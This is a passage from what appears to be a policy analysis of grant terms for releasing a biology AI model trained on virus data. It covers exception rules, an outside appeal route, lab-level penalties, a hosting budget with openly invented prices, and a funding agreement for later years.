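The fourth term follows the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels where they are stricter than the NTI scheme, so a laboratory with confidential patient samples would have to ask for the exception. The ninth term treats the models differently because the panel can later lift a needless restriction on the virus-trained model but cannot undo a premature release.

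The appeal route needs outsiders because some scientists do not trust government funders to make decisions on scientific grounds. In November 2026 the American Institute of Biological Sciences and 70 other organisations wrote to congressional leaders, asking them to block a proposed White House budget office regulation on federal grants and protect NIH's grant-making from political interference (AIBS, 2026). Precise grant terms also help, because an official who wants to cancel a grant can use a vague safety condition as a pretext.

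The penalty in the tenth term is lighter than the federal penalties and falls on the laboratory instead of the whole university, because the funder depends on the laboratory to report its own mistakes. A university that could lose all its grants over one leaked password has a strong reason not to report it. A heavier penalty would make sense if universities responded only to large threats. For a federal award, the False Claims Act would still apply to deliberate lies.

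The budget below uses invented but plausible prices. It includes the 507 hours a year estimated earlier for checking and monitoring users, and charges all staff time at $80 an hour.

| Item | Basis | Before release | Each year after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences, user agreements and export classification | Outside lawyers | $25,000 | |
| Building the hosted service | 500 hours | $40,000 | |
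| Outside security test | One contract | $20,000 | |
| Checking and monitoring users | 507 hours | | $40,560 |
| Computing | Two processors rented all year at $2.50 an hour | | $43,800 |
| Software maintenance | 200 hours | | $16,000 |
| Annual review and appeals | Fees for outside experts | | $5,000 |
| **Total** | | **$85,000** | **$105,360** |

Five years of service would bring the cost to about $612,000, adding roughly 30% to a $2 million research award. The university could save about $110,000 by not hosting the general model, but this would disadvantage biologists without suitable hardware. A shared platform would save more.

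The funder needs a separate agreement for these years because federal grants normally pay only for costs that arise during the award. The agreement also lets the funder enforce the access rules by withholding payment for hosting. The university should sign it along with the lead researcher, who may move to another institution. In the fourth year, the funder and the university should decide whether the restrictions are still worth their cost. If other groups have published similar measurements by then, the panel can lower the rating and let the laboratory release the weights. Otherwise the funder has to renew the agreement or move the model to the custodian, and someone must budget for the custodian's costs too.
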